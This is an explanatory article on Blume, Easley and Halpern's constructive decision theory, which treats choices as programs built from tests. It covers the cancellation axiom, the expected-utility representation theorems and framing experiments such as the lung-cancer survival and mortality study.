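# Constructive decision theory: Blume, Easley and Halpern on choices as programs

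## From Savage's states to choices written as programs

Constructive decision theory is an account of choice under uncertainty by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, all of Cornell University. It belongs to the tradition of subjective expected utility, in which a person ranks options by their average utility, weighted by the person's own probabilities. Most theories in that tradition start from a list of the ways the world might be and a list of the things that might happen to the person. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) starts from options written as short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares; otherwise do nothing". Blume, Easley and Halpern derive both lists, along with the probabilities and utilities, from the person's preferences among the programs.

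### Savage's framework

The standard framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who explained it with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first published in 1954). Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it, and the cook must either use it now or waste it.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
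| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The columns are states, which Savage defined as descriptions of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The entries are outcomes (Savage wrote "consequences"), which can be anything that may happen to the person, from a loss of money to the disapproval of friends. Each row is an act, which Savage defined as a function that gives an outcome for every state. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act, and Savage saw no point in telling them apart.

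The cook prefers one act to another if the cook would choose it when only those two were available. Savage assumed that such preferences are complete (they rank every pair of acts, allowing ties) and transitive. Expected utility then explains the ranking using utilities and probabilities. Suppose the cook gives utility 10 to a six-egg omelet, 9 to the same omelet with a saucer to wash, 7 to a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0 to no omelet. If the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9, the bowl scores 9 and the saucer 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8. At a probability of 0.8, the bowl drops to 8 and the saucer only to 8.6, so the cook should use the saucer.

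A representation theorem reverses this calculation. It starts with the preferences alone and proves that they obey certain axioms exactly when some probabilities and utilities reproduce them. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu summarize Savage's theorem as showing that preferences satisfying his postulates determine a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each consequence. The theorem does not describe what goes on in the cook's head. How much it justifies is disputed. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief are nor show that a rational person must maximize expected utility.

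The theorem also requires preferences over many more acts than anyone has available. With six outcomes and two states, there are 6² = 36 functions from states to outcomes, and the cook can carry out only three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Blume and colleagues point out that Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, so the person must rank uncountably many acts.

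In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a widely used variant in which an act assigns each state a lottery over outcomes with known probabilities. Their version needs only finitely many states.

### Where the states come from

Savage knew that someone has to choose the states that form the columns of a decision table. If a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage answered, the problem has four states, which combine the two possible conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to that question. Adding states for every uncertainty would eventually require a person to plan a whole life in advance for every contingency, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". People therefore have to work with "small worlds" that leave most things out. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of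 judgment and experience.

Later theorists mostly took the states as given. In an earlier draft of *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) object that "choices do not come equipped with states". People describe an option by what they would do to carry it out, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", "leave the money in the bank" or "continue to negotiate". Savage's remedy of splitting the states further helps a cook who knows which question is open, but it helps a negotiator much less, because the negotiator cannot list everything the other side might do. In practice the analyst writes the list of states, usually without discussing it, and the person deciding may not have the same list in mind.

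Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by the economist Grabiszewski on problems with finitely many states. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive and monotonic, then some choice of states and outcomes makes them fit expected utility. So the claim that someone maximizes expected utility rules out very little until one says what the states and outcomes are.

Other economists had tried to get by without a given list. David Kreps, in work of 1979 and 1992, inferred the states from choices among menus. Suppose a diner must pick today the menu from which to order on some evening months away. A diner who knew exactly what she would fancy that evening would value a menu by its best dish, and a second dish would add nothing. If she prefers a menu of fish and steak both to fish alone and to steak alone, she must think that her taste could go either way. Kreps treated each possible later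 taste as a state *s* and showed that, under weak axioms, a menu *x* has the value

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum runs over the dishes *b* in *x*.

In words: find the utility of the best dish under each possible taste, then add up.

But the same preferences can fit quite different sets of states. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) consider a diner who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. For three dishes, they give two sets of later tastes with no taste in common that both produce this ranking. They fixed this by allowing menus to include lotteries over dishes. Adding the right lottery makes a menu more valuable under one set of tastes and leaves its value unchanged under the other, so the diner's choices can distinguish the two sets. The set of states is then essentially unique, provided that each later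 taste obeys expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004), in *Subjective Distributions*, dropped states altogether. For example, a person might have to choose which of three urns to draw a ball from, where the balls come in four possible colours and the colour drawn decides the prize. A state in the usual sense specifies the colour from every urn, so there are 4³ = 64 states and 63 probabilities to assess. Comparing the urns requires only the distribution of colours in each, which takes nine numbers in all. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive those distributions from how a person ranks the urns as the payoffs attached to the colours vary. Their method requires that the payoffs already be utilities or that the person be neutral towards risk.

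Karni (2005), in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World*, also did without states and let the probabilities depend on what the person does. In a medical example from *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008), a person's later health determines what an insurance policy pays, much as a state would, but diet and exercise change the odds. Karni also disagreed with Savage about whether choices reveal beliefs. The ranking of acts stays the same if we multiply the probability of one state by a positive number, divide every utility in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only by the convention that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

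Each of these theories still begins with a formal list of dishes, colours or conditions of health. Blume, Easley and Halpern wanted to begin instead with what a person can say about the decision. They wrote their first version for a conference on decision theory that the Danish economist Karl Vind organized in May 2004. They published a short version, *Redoing the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2006), at a conference on knowledge representation, a branch of artificial intelligence. A working paper titled *Constructive Decision Theory* followed (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2009), and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final article in September 2021.

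In that article, Blume and colleagues motivate their approach by saying that for many decisions it is "ridiculous" to assume a natural set of states that people could articulate. They find it equally absurd to assume that people in such circumstances could rank every pair of alternatives, so they allow incomplete preferences.

### The language of tests and programs

The construction uses two finite sets. The first contains basic tests, which are statements about the world that are either true or false, such as "the economy will be strong next year" or "the moon is in the seventh house". Combining these with "and" and "not" gives further tests. "Or" needs no separate rule, since "t₁ or t₂" is short for "not (not t₁ and not t₂)".

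The theory also starts with a set of primitive choices, which are basic actions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" that it does not break down further. Every primitive choice is a program. If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are programs, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a program. Programs can be nested to any depth because *a* and *b* can themselves have this form.

A richer language adds randomization. For any number *r* from 0 to 1, *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* is also a program, one that carries out *a* with probability *r* and *b* with probability 1 − *r*. These probabilities are objective, like those of a fair coin. Programs can mix randomization and conditions freely.

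Explaining what a program means requires the notion of an atom. For each basic test, an atom contains either the test or its negation. Two basic tests give four atoms and *n* give 2ⁿ, so twenty give 1,048,576.

Take the tests t₁, "the broker recommends IBM", and t₂, "the economy will be strong next year", and this program:

if t₁ then buy IBM, else (if t₂ then buy Alphabet, else do nothing).

The first branch applies wherever t₁ is true, regardless of t₂. Otherwise the program in brackets runs, and t₂ determines which of its branches applies.

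| Atom | Primitive choice |
|---|---|
| t₁ and t₂ | buy IBM |
| t₁ and not t₂ | buy IBM |
| not t₁ and t₂ | buy Alphabet |
| not t₁ and not t₂ | do nothing |

The same procedure works for every program without randomization. A primitive choice has the same entry at all atoms. The table for "if *t* then *a* else *b*" has the entry of *a* at each atom that implies *t* and the entry of *b* at the others. An atom fixes the truth of every basic test, and therefore of every compound test, so every entry in the table is filled. With three primitive choices and four atoms there are 3⁴ = 81 possible tables, though the language contains infinitely many programs.

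Many programs must therefore have the same table. "If not t₁ then (if t₂ then buy Alphabet, else do nothing), else buy IBM" is a different string from the program above but has the same four entries. Savage also considered conditional plans, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". But a Savage act is a function, so two wordings of the same function are the same act. Blume and colleagues make the wording itself the object of choice. Whether a person treats two wordings alike then depends on an axiom about preferences or a belief about the world.

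### From a program to a Savage act

The table assigns primitive choices to atoms, whereas a Savage act assigns outcomes to states. To get from the table to an act, we choose a set of states and specify the states in which each test is true. Under ordinary logic, "t₁ and t₂" is true in the states where both tests are true, and "not *t*" is true in all the states where *t* is false. We also assign each primitive choice an outcome in every state. The outcomes of conditional choices follow from these assignments, since "if *t* then *a* else *b*" has the same outcome as *a* in states where *t* is true and the same outcome as *b* in all other states.

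Suppose that the four atoms serve as the states, that either stock gains if the economy is strong and loses if it is weak, and that doing nothing leaves the person's wealth unchanged. In the table's order, the program becomes the act "gain, loss, gain, no change". Someone else may believe that Alphabet's performance doesn't depend on the economy. That person's states would have to record how Alphabet does, which neither test mentions, and the same program would become a different act. States can therefore record more than the atoms do. The paper's theorems prove that states and outcomes exist for people whose preferences among programs satisfy an axiom called cancellation, so nobody has to supply them in advance.

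Programs with randomization become Anscombe–Aumann acts. For example, "½ buy IBM + ½ (if t₂ then buy Alphabet, else do nothing)" gives an even chance of the outcome of buying IBM and the outcome of buying Alphabet in a state where t₂ is true. Where t₂ is false, the outcome of doing nothing replaces the outcome of buying Alphabet. A primitive choice has a single outcome in each state, so the only lotteries are those written into the program. Blume and colleagues call this restriction largely a matter of taste.

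The last ingredient is the person's theory, the set of tests that he or she takes for granted. An interpretation respects a theory if every test in it is true in every state. Blume and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the interest rate in period 2 is 4% or 5% and that it will be the same in period 3. Four basic tests, one for each rate in each period, make 16 atoms. The formula in the paper says that the period-2 rate is 4% or 5%, and that each rate holds in period 2 exactly when it holds in period 3. Only three atoms are consistent with this formula, and in one of them the rate is both 4% and 5%, because "or" permits both. To exclude that case, the theory must contain a further test, even though it is obvious that the rate can't be both. Checking whether a test is consistent with a theory can be slow when there are many tests, because the problem is NP-complete, and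 nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case.

Two programs are equivalent relative to a theory if they become the same act under every interpretation that respects the theory. "If the rate is 4% in period 2, buy bonds, else wait" and the same program with "period 3" in place of "period 2" are equivalent for someone who assumes that rates are constant. For someone who doesn't, they are different options, and that person can prefer one to the other without making a logical mistake. The paper explains framing effects, in which describing the same options differently changes the choice, in a similar way. The two descriptions are equivalent in the experimenter's theory but may not be in the subject's.

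## The axioms and the expected-utility theorem

A person's preferences among programs are judgments of the form "*a* is at least as good as *b*", written *a* ≿ *b*. Blume and colleagues allow these judgments to be incomplete and don't assume at the outset that they are transitive. For programs without randomization, a single axiom, cancellation, is enough to make the preferences fit expected utility.

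### Cancellation

In its simplest form, the cancellation axiom concerns two columns that list the same programs, equally often, in different orders. If the left program is at least as good as the right one on every line but the last, then the right program must be at least as good as the left one on the last line. Otherwise the person would like the left program at least as much on every line, and strictly more on the last, even though both columns contain the same programs.

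This form of the axiom is equivalent to reflexivity and transitivity. Columns of length one give reflexivity, *a* ≿ *a*. Setting *a*, *b*, *c* against *b*, *c*, *a* gives transitivity, because if *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *c*, the last line requires *a* ≿ *c*. Conversely, the program at the bottom right has a match in the left column, which is at least as good as the program to its right. That program also has a match in the left column, and so on until the chain reaches the bottom left. By transitivity, the bottom-right program is at least as good as the bottom-left one, as the axiom requires.

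The theorem needs a stronger form, in which two columns match if, at every atom consistent with the person's theory, they select the same primitive choices equally often. Let *t* be "the economy will be strong next year", *a* "buy IBM" and *b* "do nothing". Suppose the left column contains *a* and *b*, and the right column contains "if *t* then *a* else *b*" and "if *t* then *b* else *a*". The columns share no program, but they match because each buys once and does nothing once whether the economy is strong or weak. So if buying outright is at least as good as buying only in a strong economy, then buying only in a weak economy must be at least as good as doing nothing. In each comparison, the two programs differ only in whether they buy when the economy is weak.

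Programs that are equivalent relative to the person's theory match as columns of length one, so the person must be indifferent between them. The atom-by-atom form also implies independence, meaning that what happens when a test fails can't change the ranking of what happens when it holds. Suppose that "if *t* then *a* else *c*" is at least as good as "if *t* then *b* else *c*". Then the same ranking holds when any other program *d* replaces *c* in both.

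| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| if *t* then *a* else *c* | if *t* then *b* else *c* |
| if *t* then *b* else *d* | if *t* then *a* else *d* |

Suppose "if *t* then *a* else *c*" is at least as good as "if *t* then *b* else *c*". Put the first in a column with "if *t* then *b* else *d*", and the second in a column with "if *t* then *a* else *d*". Both columns contain *a* and *b* where *t* is true, and *c* and *d* where it is false. By the cancellation axiom, "if *t* then *a* else *d*" must then be at least as good as "if *t* then *b* else *d*". Savage's sure-thing principle rests on the same idea.

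Cancellation demands more than independence, as Blume and colleagues show with an example of nine acts. In the language of programs, it needs one test *t* and three primitive choices A, B and C. Write AB for "if *t* then A else B", and suppose that someone ranks the nine possibilities like this, from best to worst:

AA, AB, BA, BB, CA, AC, BC, CB, CC.

The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. Whatever happens on one side of the test, the person prefers A to B and B to C on the other side. But consider these three comparisons, in all of which the person prefers the program on the left:

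| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| AB | BA |
| BC | CB |
| CA | AC |

Each column selects A, B and C once where *t* is true and once where it is false. Given the top two lines, cancellation requires AC to be at least as good as CA, but the ranking puts CA above AC. No expected-utility formula could produce this ranking, because it would give each of A, B and C a value where *t* is true and a value where it is false. The two columns would then have the same total, so the left column could not be worth more on every line.

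Columns can have any length, so cancellation is an infinite family of conditions. For a finite set of options, finitely many of these conditions are enough, because there are only finitely many possible preference relations on the set, and so lengthening the columns can rule out further relations only finitely many times. Blume and colleagues give no bound on the length required, and no single length works for every problem.

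Incomplete preferences require a slightly stronger version of cancellation, in which the last pair of programs may be repeated on several lines. If the left-hand program is at least as good as the right-hand one on every other line, then the right-hand program of the repeated pair must be at least as good as the left-hand one. When preferences are complete, this version follows from ordinary cancellation. If its conclusion failed, the person would prefer the left-hand program on all the repeated lines, and applying ordinary cancellation with one of those lines last would contradict that.

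Few people check their preferences against columns of programs, but Blume and colleagues argue that anyone who maximizes expected utility, given her own view of the world, satisfies cancellation even if she has never heard of it. Someone who violates cancellation therefore does not maximize expected utility under any view of the world that respects her theory.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 covers preferences over any set of programs without randomization. They satisfy the stronger version of cancellation exactly when they have an expected-utility representation that respects the person's theory. If the preferences are complete, ordinary cancellation suffices, and the representation needs only one probability distribution *p* and one utility function *u*. The atoms consistent with the theory can serve as the states, and

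*a* ≿ *b* exactly when Σₛ p(s) u(a(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) u(b(s)),

where *a*(*s*) is the outcome of program *a* in state *s*.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If expected utility describes the preferences, matching columns have the same total expected utility. So if the left column has at least as much expected utility as the right on every line but the last, it can't have more on the last line.

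The other direction requires constructing probabilities and utilities from the ranking alone. For complete preferences, the proof first turns each program into a vector with one coordinate for each pair of an atom and a primitive choice. The coordinate is 1 if the program selects that choice at that atom and 0 otherwise. With the single test *t* and the choices *a* and *b*, there are four coordinates.

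| Program | *t*, *a* | *t*, *b* | not *t*, *a* | not *t*, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| if *t* then *a* else *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| if *t* then *b* else *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two columns of programs match at every atom exactly when their vectors have the same sum, so cancellation becomes a statement about adding vectors.

Next, each pair with *x* ≿ *y* gives a difference, the vector of *x* minus the vector of *y*. There are only finitely many different vectors, so the set of differences is finite. Multiplying these differences by non-negative numbers and adding the results produces a cone, a set of vectors that spreads out from the origin.

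Cancellation ensures that the cone contains the difference *x* − *y* only if the person ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. If *x* − *y* lies in the cone, it is a weighted sum of preferred differences. All the entries are 0, 1 or −1, so the weights can be chosen to be fractions. Multiplying by a common denominator then shows that some number of copies of *x* − *y* equals a sum of preferred differences, each repeated a whole number of times. Moving every subtracted program to the other side of the equation gives two matching columns of programs. Some lines contain the known preferences, with the better program on the left, and the remaining lines all have *y* on the left and *x* on the right. By cancellation, *x* ≿ *y*.

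Now suppose the person strictly prefers *x* to *y*. The reverse difference, *y* − *x*, must lie outside the cone. A cone generated by finitely many vectors is convex and closed (it contains its boundary), so a plane through the origin can separate it from any point outside it. A list of numbers *u*, one for each coordinate, defines the plane. Multiplying each coordinate of a vector by the matching number in *u* and adding the results gives a score that is never negative inside the cone and is negative for *y* − *x*.

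Each strict preference yields a list of this kind, and there are only finitely many to consider. Adding the lists gives a single *u* under which the preferred program scores higher in every strict preference. If the person is indifferent between two programs, both differences lie in the cone, so the programs have equal scores.

The result is a number u(atom, choice) for each choice at each atom, and a program's score is the sum of the numbers for the choice it gives at each atom. In the example, suppose the person ranks the four programs in the order of the table, with *a* best. The numbers 0.6 for *a* when *t* is true, 0.4 for *a* when *t* is false, and 0 for *b* in both cases fit this ranking, because they give the programs scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

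So far there are no probabilities. To introduce them, choose any distribution *p* that gives every atom a positive probability. Let the outcome of a choice be the pair of the atom and the choice, such as "having bought IBM in a strong economy", and give it the utility

v(atom, choice) = u(atom, choice) / p(atom).

Computing expected utility multiplies each term by p(atom) again, which restores the original scores. That completes the proof.

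### Beliefs that the preferences do not fix

The last step works for *any* positive distribution, so we can't infer from the theorem what the person believes. Here are two representations for the investor who ranks *a* first, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*", then "if *t* then *b* else *a*", and *b* last.

| Program | p(t) = 0.6; *a* is worth 1, *b* is worth 0 | p(t) = 0.3; *a* is worth 2 if *t* and 4/7 if not, *b* is worth 0 |
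|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1 |
| if *t* then *a* else *b* | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| if *t* then *b* else *a* | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the investor expects a strong economy and values the shares equally whether or not it is strong. In the right-hand column, she thinks a strong economy is unlikely but values the shares much more if the economy is strong. We could not distinguish the two investors by their choices among these programs. Any probability *q* strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same scores if *a* is worth 0.6/*q* when *t* is true and 0.4/(1 − *q*) when it is false.

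Requiring buying to have the same outcome in both kinds of economy could rule out the right-hand column, but every probability above 0.5 and below 1 would still fit, because all of them rank the four programs in the same order. Blume and colleagues attribute this remaining range to the small number of options. Savage's far larger set of acts narrows the range.

More options would not remove the freedom to divide by a different *p*, a freedom Karni also found in Savage's theory. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler let the utility of an outcome depend on the event in which it occurs. Many probability distributions then fit, and they offer an economic argument for selecting one. Blume and colleagues conclude from their own proof that expected utility doesn't come "for free". In these problems, they say, talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something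 outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

### Incomplete preferences and updating

People may fail to rank two options because the options are obscure, there is no time to think, or working out the consequences would take too much effort. Blume and colleagues represent these incomplete preferences with a set of pairs, each with a utility function and a probability distribution. One program is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. If each program has the higher expected utility under some pair, the person does not rank them, which is different from being indifferent between them.

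The set can always share a single utility function, but then the atoms may be too few to serve as states. Suppose that there are no tests and only two primitive choices, *a* and *b*, which the person can't compare. There is then only one atom. If it were the only state, it would have probability 1, and a single utility function would rank the two choices. With two states, *a* can give a good outcome in the first and a bad outcome in the second, while *b* does the reverse. Then *a* has the higher expected utility under a distribution that gives the first state probability 1, and *b* does under one that gives the second state probability 1. Alternatively, one state is enough if we allow two utility functions that rank the choices in opposite orders. The appendix proves that the atoms always suffice as states when several utility functions are allowed.

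With a single utility function, the general construction makes each state a pair: an atom, which describes the world, and a way of completing the person's ranking without violating cancellation. The example has three completions, with *a* ahead, *b* ahead, or the two tied. Each probability distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to one completion and spreads its probability over the atoms. Uncertainty about the completion resembles that of Kreps's diner, who is uncertain about her own tastes.

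These states let us treat two kinds of learning alike. In one, the person learns a fact, namely that some test *t* is true. She then ranks *a* and *b* as she previously ranked "if *t* then *a* else *c*" and "if *t* then *b* else *c*". By independence, the choice of *c* doesn't matter. Blume and colleagues prove that ordinary conditioning represents this change. We discard any distribution that gave *t* probability zero, condition the others on *t*, and keep the utilities the same.

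It may seem odd that conditioning works when the probabilities were arbitrary to begin with. But the expected utility of a program after learning *t* is

(1 / p(t)) × the sum of u(atom, choice) over the atoms where *t* is true.

Changing *p* changes only the factor in front, which is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect the new ranking. The two investors in the table above will keep making identical choices after any news about the economy.

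The other kind of learning is to form a preference. Suppose the person who could not compare *a* and *b* decides that *a* is at least as good. She adds this judgment to her ranking, together with everything that cancellation then implies. In the representation, this means conditioning on the completions that agree with the judgment, which removes the one with *b* ahead. Of the two that remain, one puts *a* ahead and the other ranks them equally, so she now prefers *a*.

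### Randomized programs

When programs can include randomization, the coordinates of a vector become probabilities. For the program ½*a* + ½*b*, each 0 and 1 becomes ½. Cancellation then compares the sums of these probabilities in the two columns. On a suitable set of lotteries, Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation is equivalent to reflexivity, transitivity and a version of the standard independence axiom, under which *a* ≿ *b* exactly when *ra* + (1 − *r*)*c* ≿ *rb* + (1 − *r*)*c*. The equivalence covers only rational *r*, because a column can repeat a program only a whole number of times.

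Theorem 3 adds a continuity axiom to cover the other numbers. If one sequence of programs approaches *a* and another approaches *b*, and each program in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then *a* ≿ *b*. The proof is much the same as before, except that the set of preferred differences may now be infinite, so the continuity axiom is needed to make the cone closed.

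The usual continuity condition, the Archimedean axiom, is too strong for incomplete preferences. It requires that if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, some mixture of *a* and *c* is better than *b*. Blume and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and three bets, where each bet pays 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. A decision maker considers every distribution in which state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and state 2 at least as likely as state 3. She prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 2 to bet 3. But one of her distributions gives states 1 and 2 probability ½ each and state 3 probability 0. Under that distribution, bet 2 has expected value ½, while a mixture with weight *r* on bet 1 and the rest on bet 3 has expected value only *r*/2. So no mixture of bets 1 and 3 is better than bet 2, even though her set of distributions represents her preferences.

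If preferences are complete, randomization determines the expected utility of every program once a zero and a unit are chosen. Suppose the investor is indifferent between "if *t* then *a* else *b*" and a lottery that yields *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* otherwise. If *a* is worth 1 and *b* is worth 0, the program must be worth 0.6. Without randomization, it could have been worth anything between 0.5 and 1. But both columns of the investor's table give the program this value, so p(*t*) could still be 0.6 or 0.3.

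### Fixed outcomes

In some problems the outcomes are clear from the start, as with insurance policies and shares, which pay money. Theorem 4 takes a given set of outcomes, treats them as primitive choices too, such as "receive $50,000", and represents the preferences with those outcomes and one utility function.

This requires further axioms. There must be a best and a worst outcome, with every primitive choice ranked between them whichever test holds. The person must be able to compare all lotteries over the outcomes, and must rank them the same way whichever test she supposes to be true. Both conditions exclude "null" tests, where she never cares what happens if the test holds.

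Comparing the outcomes without the lotteries would not be enough. Suppose that someone prefers $50,000 to nothing and is indifferent between a holiday and the program "if *t* then $0 else $50,000", but can't compare this program with its reverse, "if *t* then $50,000 else $0". With a single utility function, her set of distributions must include one that makes *t* more likely than not and another that makes it less likely than not. If the utility of $0 is zero, the program is worth less than half the utility of $50,000 under the first distribution and more than half under the second. The holiday has only one utility, so it can't equal both values.

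Fixed outcomes also require more states, even for someone with complete preferences. Suppose there are no tests and three primitive choices: receive $50,000, receive $0, or buy 100 shares of Alphabet. The person ranks the shares between the two sums. With one state, buying would have to yield either $50,000 or $0, and she would be indifferent between the shares and that sum. With two equally likely states, the shares can yield $50,000 in one and $0 in the other. Blume and colleagues describe these as states in which Alphabet is a good or a bad investment, although the person's language has no test for that. Another person with the same ranking might have such a test. Her representation could be identical, but she could also discuss with other people whether Alphabet is a good investment.

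The general construction treats every primitive choice that isn't one of the given outcomes as a bet between the best and worst outcomes, with odds set to match how much the person values that choice. Neither person has to believe that the shares will end up worth exactly $50,000 or nothing. A single state would be enough if primitive choices could have lotteries as outcomes.

With outcomes fixed, complete preferences over randomized programs determine the probability of a test if each outcome has the same utility whether or not the test is true. On that assumption, someone who is indifferent between "if *t* then $50,000 else $0" and a 60% chance of $50,000 must have p(*t*) = 0.6. The axioms don't establish the assumption. They require only that she rank lotteries over the outcomes the same way whether *t* is true or false. She would do so, and would make exactly the same choices, if p(*t*)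 were 0.3 and $50,000 were worth 2 to her when *t* is true and 4/7 when it is false.

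## The 2021 paper: framing, faulty logic and what can be tested

Cancellation constrains only programs that match according to the person's own theory, which may differ from the experimenter's. Blume and colleagues use this difference to explain several well-known experiments.

### The lung-cancer experiment

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read how many patients live and others how many die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reprint the wording, which gave these figures for every 100 patients:

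| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of the 247 respondents who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Physicians were as susceptible as patients. Each respondent saw only one version, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 in every 100 people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report the 1982 shares for surgery as 75% and 58%. That leaves 25% and 42% for radiation, a smaller gap in the same direction.

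Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live through the post-operative period" and "10 of 100 die in it" as separate basic tests. Let t₁ be the compound test that combines all the survival figures, and t₂ the one that combines all the mortality figures. A reader of the survival version compares "if t₁ then surgery, else *a*" with "if t₁ then radiation, else *a*", where *a* can be any program because it appears in both. A reader of the mortality version makes the same comparison with t₂.

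Suppose the four combinations of t₁ and t₂ are equally likely, *a* is worth 0, and the treatments have these utilities:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Only t₁ is true | 3 | 2 |
| Only t₂ is true | 2 | 3 |
| Both are true | 2 | 2 |

In the survival version, surgery scores (3 + 2)/4 = 1.25 and radiation scores (2 + 2)/4 = 1. In the mortality version, the scores are reversed. A single expected-utility formula produces both choices, so they satisfy cancellation.

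In the top row, "90 live" is true and "10 die" is false. Someone who takes "t₁ if and only if t₂" for granted excludes that row and the one below it. For her, "if t₁ then surgery, else *a*" and "if t₂ then surgery, else *a*" select the same primitive choice at every remaining atom, so she must be indifferent between them. She must also be indifferent between the two corresponding radiation programs. Therefore, if she prefers surgery in one version, she must prefer it in the other. Six equivalences of the form "90 live if and only if 10 die" in her theory are enough for this result.

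The model permits a framing effect but doesn't predict its direction. If we swap the 3s and 2s in the table, radiation becomes the preferred choice under the survival figures. Tversky and Kahneman explain the direction by arguing that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

Macchi and Zulato offer another explanation. The mortality figures are running totals, but readers may add them up, which gives 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths from surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 from radiation. In one experiment with 90 students, 64.4% chose surgery after reading the original survival figures and 22.2% after the mortality figures. Another 90 students read versions that made the sequence explicit, such as "22 more will have died by one year", and the shares choosing surgery were 73.3% and 71.1%. In another experiment, which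 used only mortality figures, about half of those who read the running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read separate figures for each period.

Readers who add up the totals may know that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, but they read "32 die by the end of the first year" differently from how the experimenter meant it. The constructive model can represent either this misreading or an error in logic, and we can't tell from people's choices in the two original versions which mistake they made.

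Blume and colleagues also disagree with Tversky and Kahneman about whether these choices are irrational. Tversky and Kahneman hold that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as the same problem, whether or not she does reflect. They regard this principle as essential to rationality and conclude that no theory can be both a good standard for choice and an accurate description of it. Blume and colleagues object to a notion of rationality that amounts to agreeing with the experimenter, and they judge consistency by the theory a person has rather than the one she would have after thinking.

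### Pensions, savings and insurance

The 2021 paper applies the same treatment to pension defaults. A company can enrol employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, or enrol only those who opt in, and the default greatly affects how many take part. Let t₁ describe the opt-out rule and t₂ the opt-in rule. Then "if t₁ then do nothing, else *a*" and "if t₂ then choose the active option, else *a*" both put the employee in the plan. Blume and colleagues suggest that an employee with limited time or attention may miss this and do nothing under either rule.

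Another case comes from a 2001 survey by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, who asked employees to divide their retirement savings between two funds. In one version, one fund held stocks and the other held bonds. In another, the bond fund was replaced by a fund that held half stocks and half bonds. Many employees split their money evenly in both versions, which put 50% in stocks in the first and 75% in the second. Replacing the words "stock" and "bond" with the distribution of returns made no difference, so confusion about those words can't explain the result.

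These examples fit the model less neatly than the cancer experiment. The two pension rules differ in substance, not just in wording, and the programs that lead to the same result use different primitive choices. A theory contains only tests, so it cannot include a statement that such programs are equivalent. Blume and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on the person's preferences to show which programs she regards as the same. An employee who dislikes paperwork could also do nothing under both rules without making a mistake.

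The insurance example concerns extensionality, the principle that different descriptions of an event should get the same probability. In a 1993 experiment, Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against hospitalization for any disease than against hospitalization for any reason, although the second policy covers accidents as well. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler responded in 1994 with support theory, which attaches likelihoods to descriptions. Each description has a degree of support *s*, and a broad description has no more support than a list of its parts. For home insurance, this means

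s(damage) ≤ s(storm, fire or other damage) = s(storm) + s(fire) + s(other damage).

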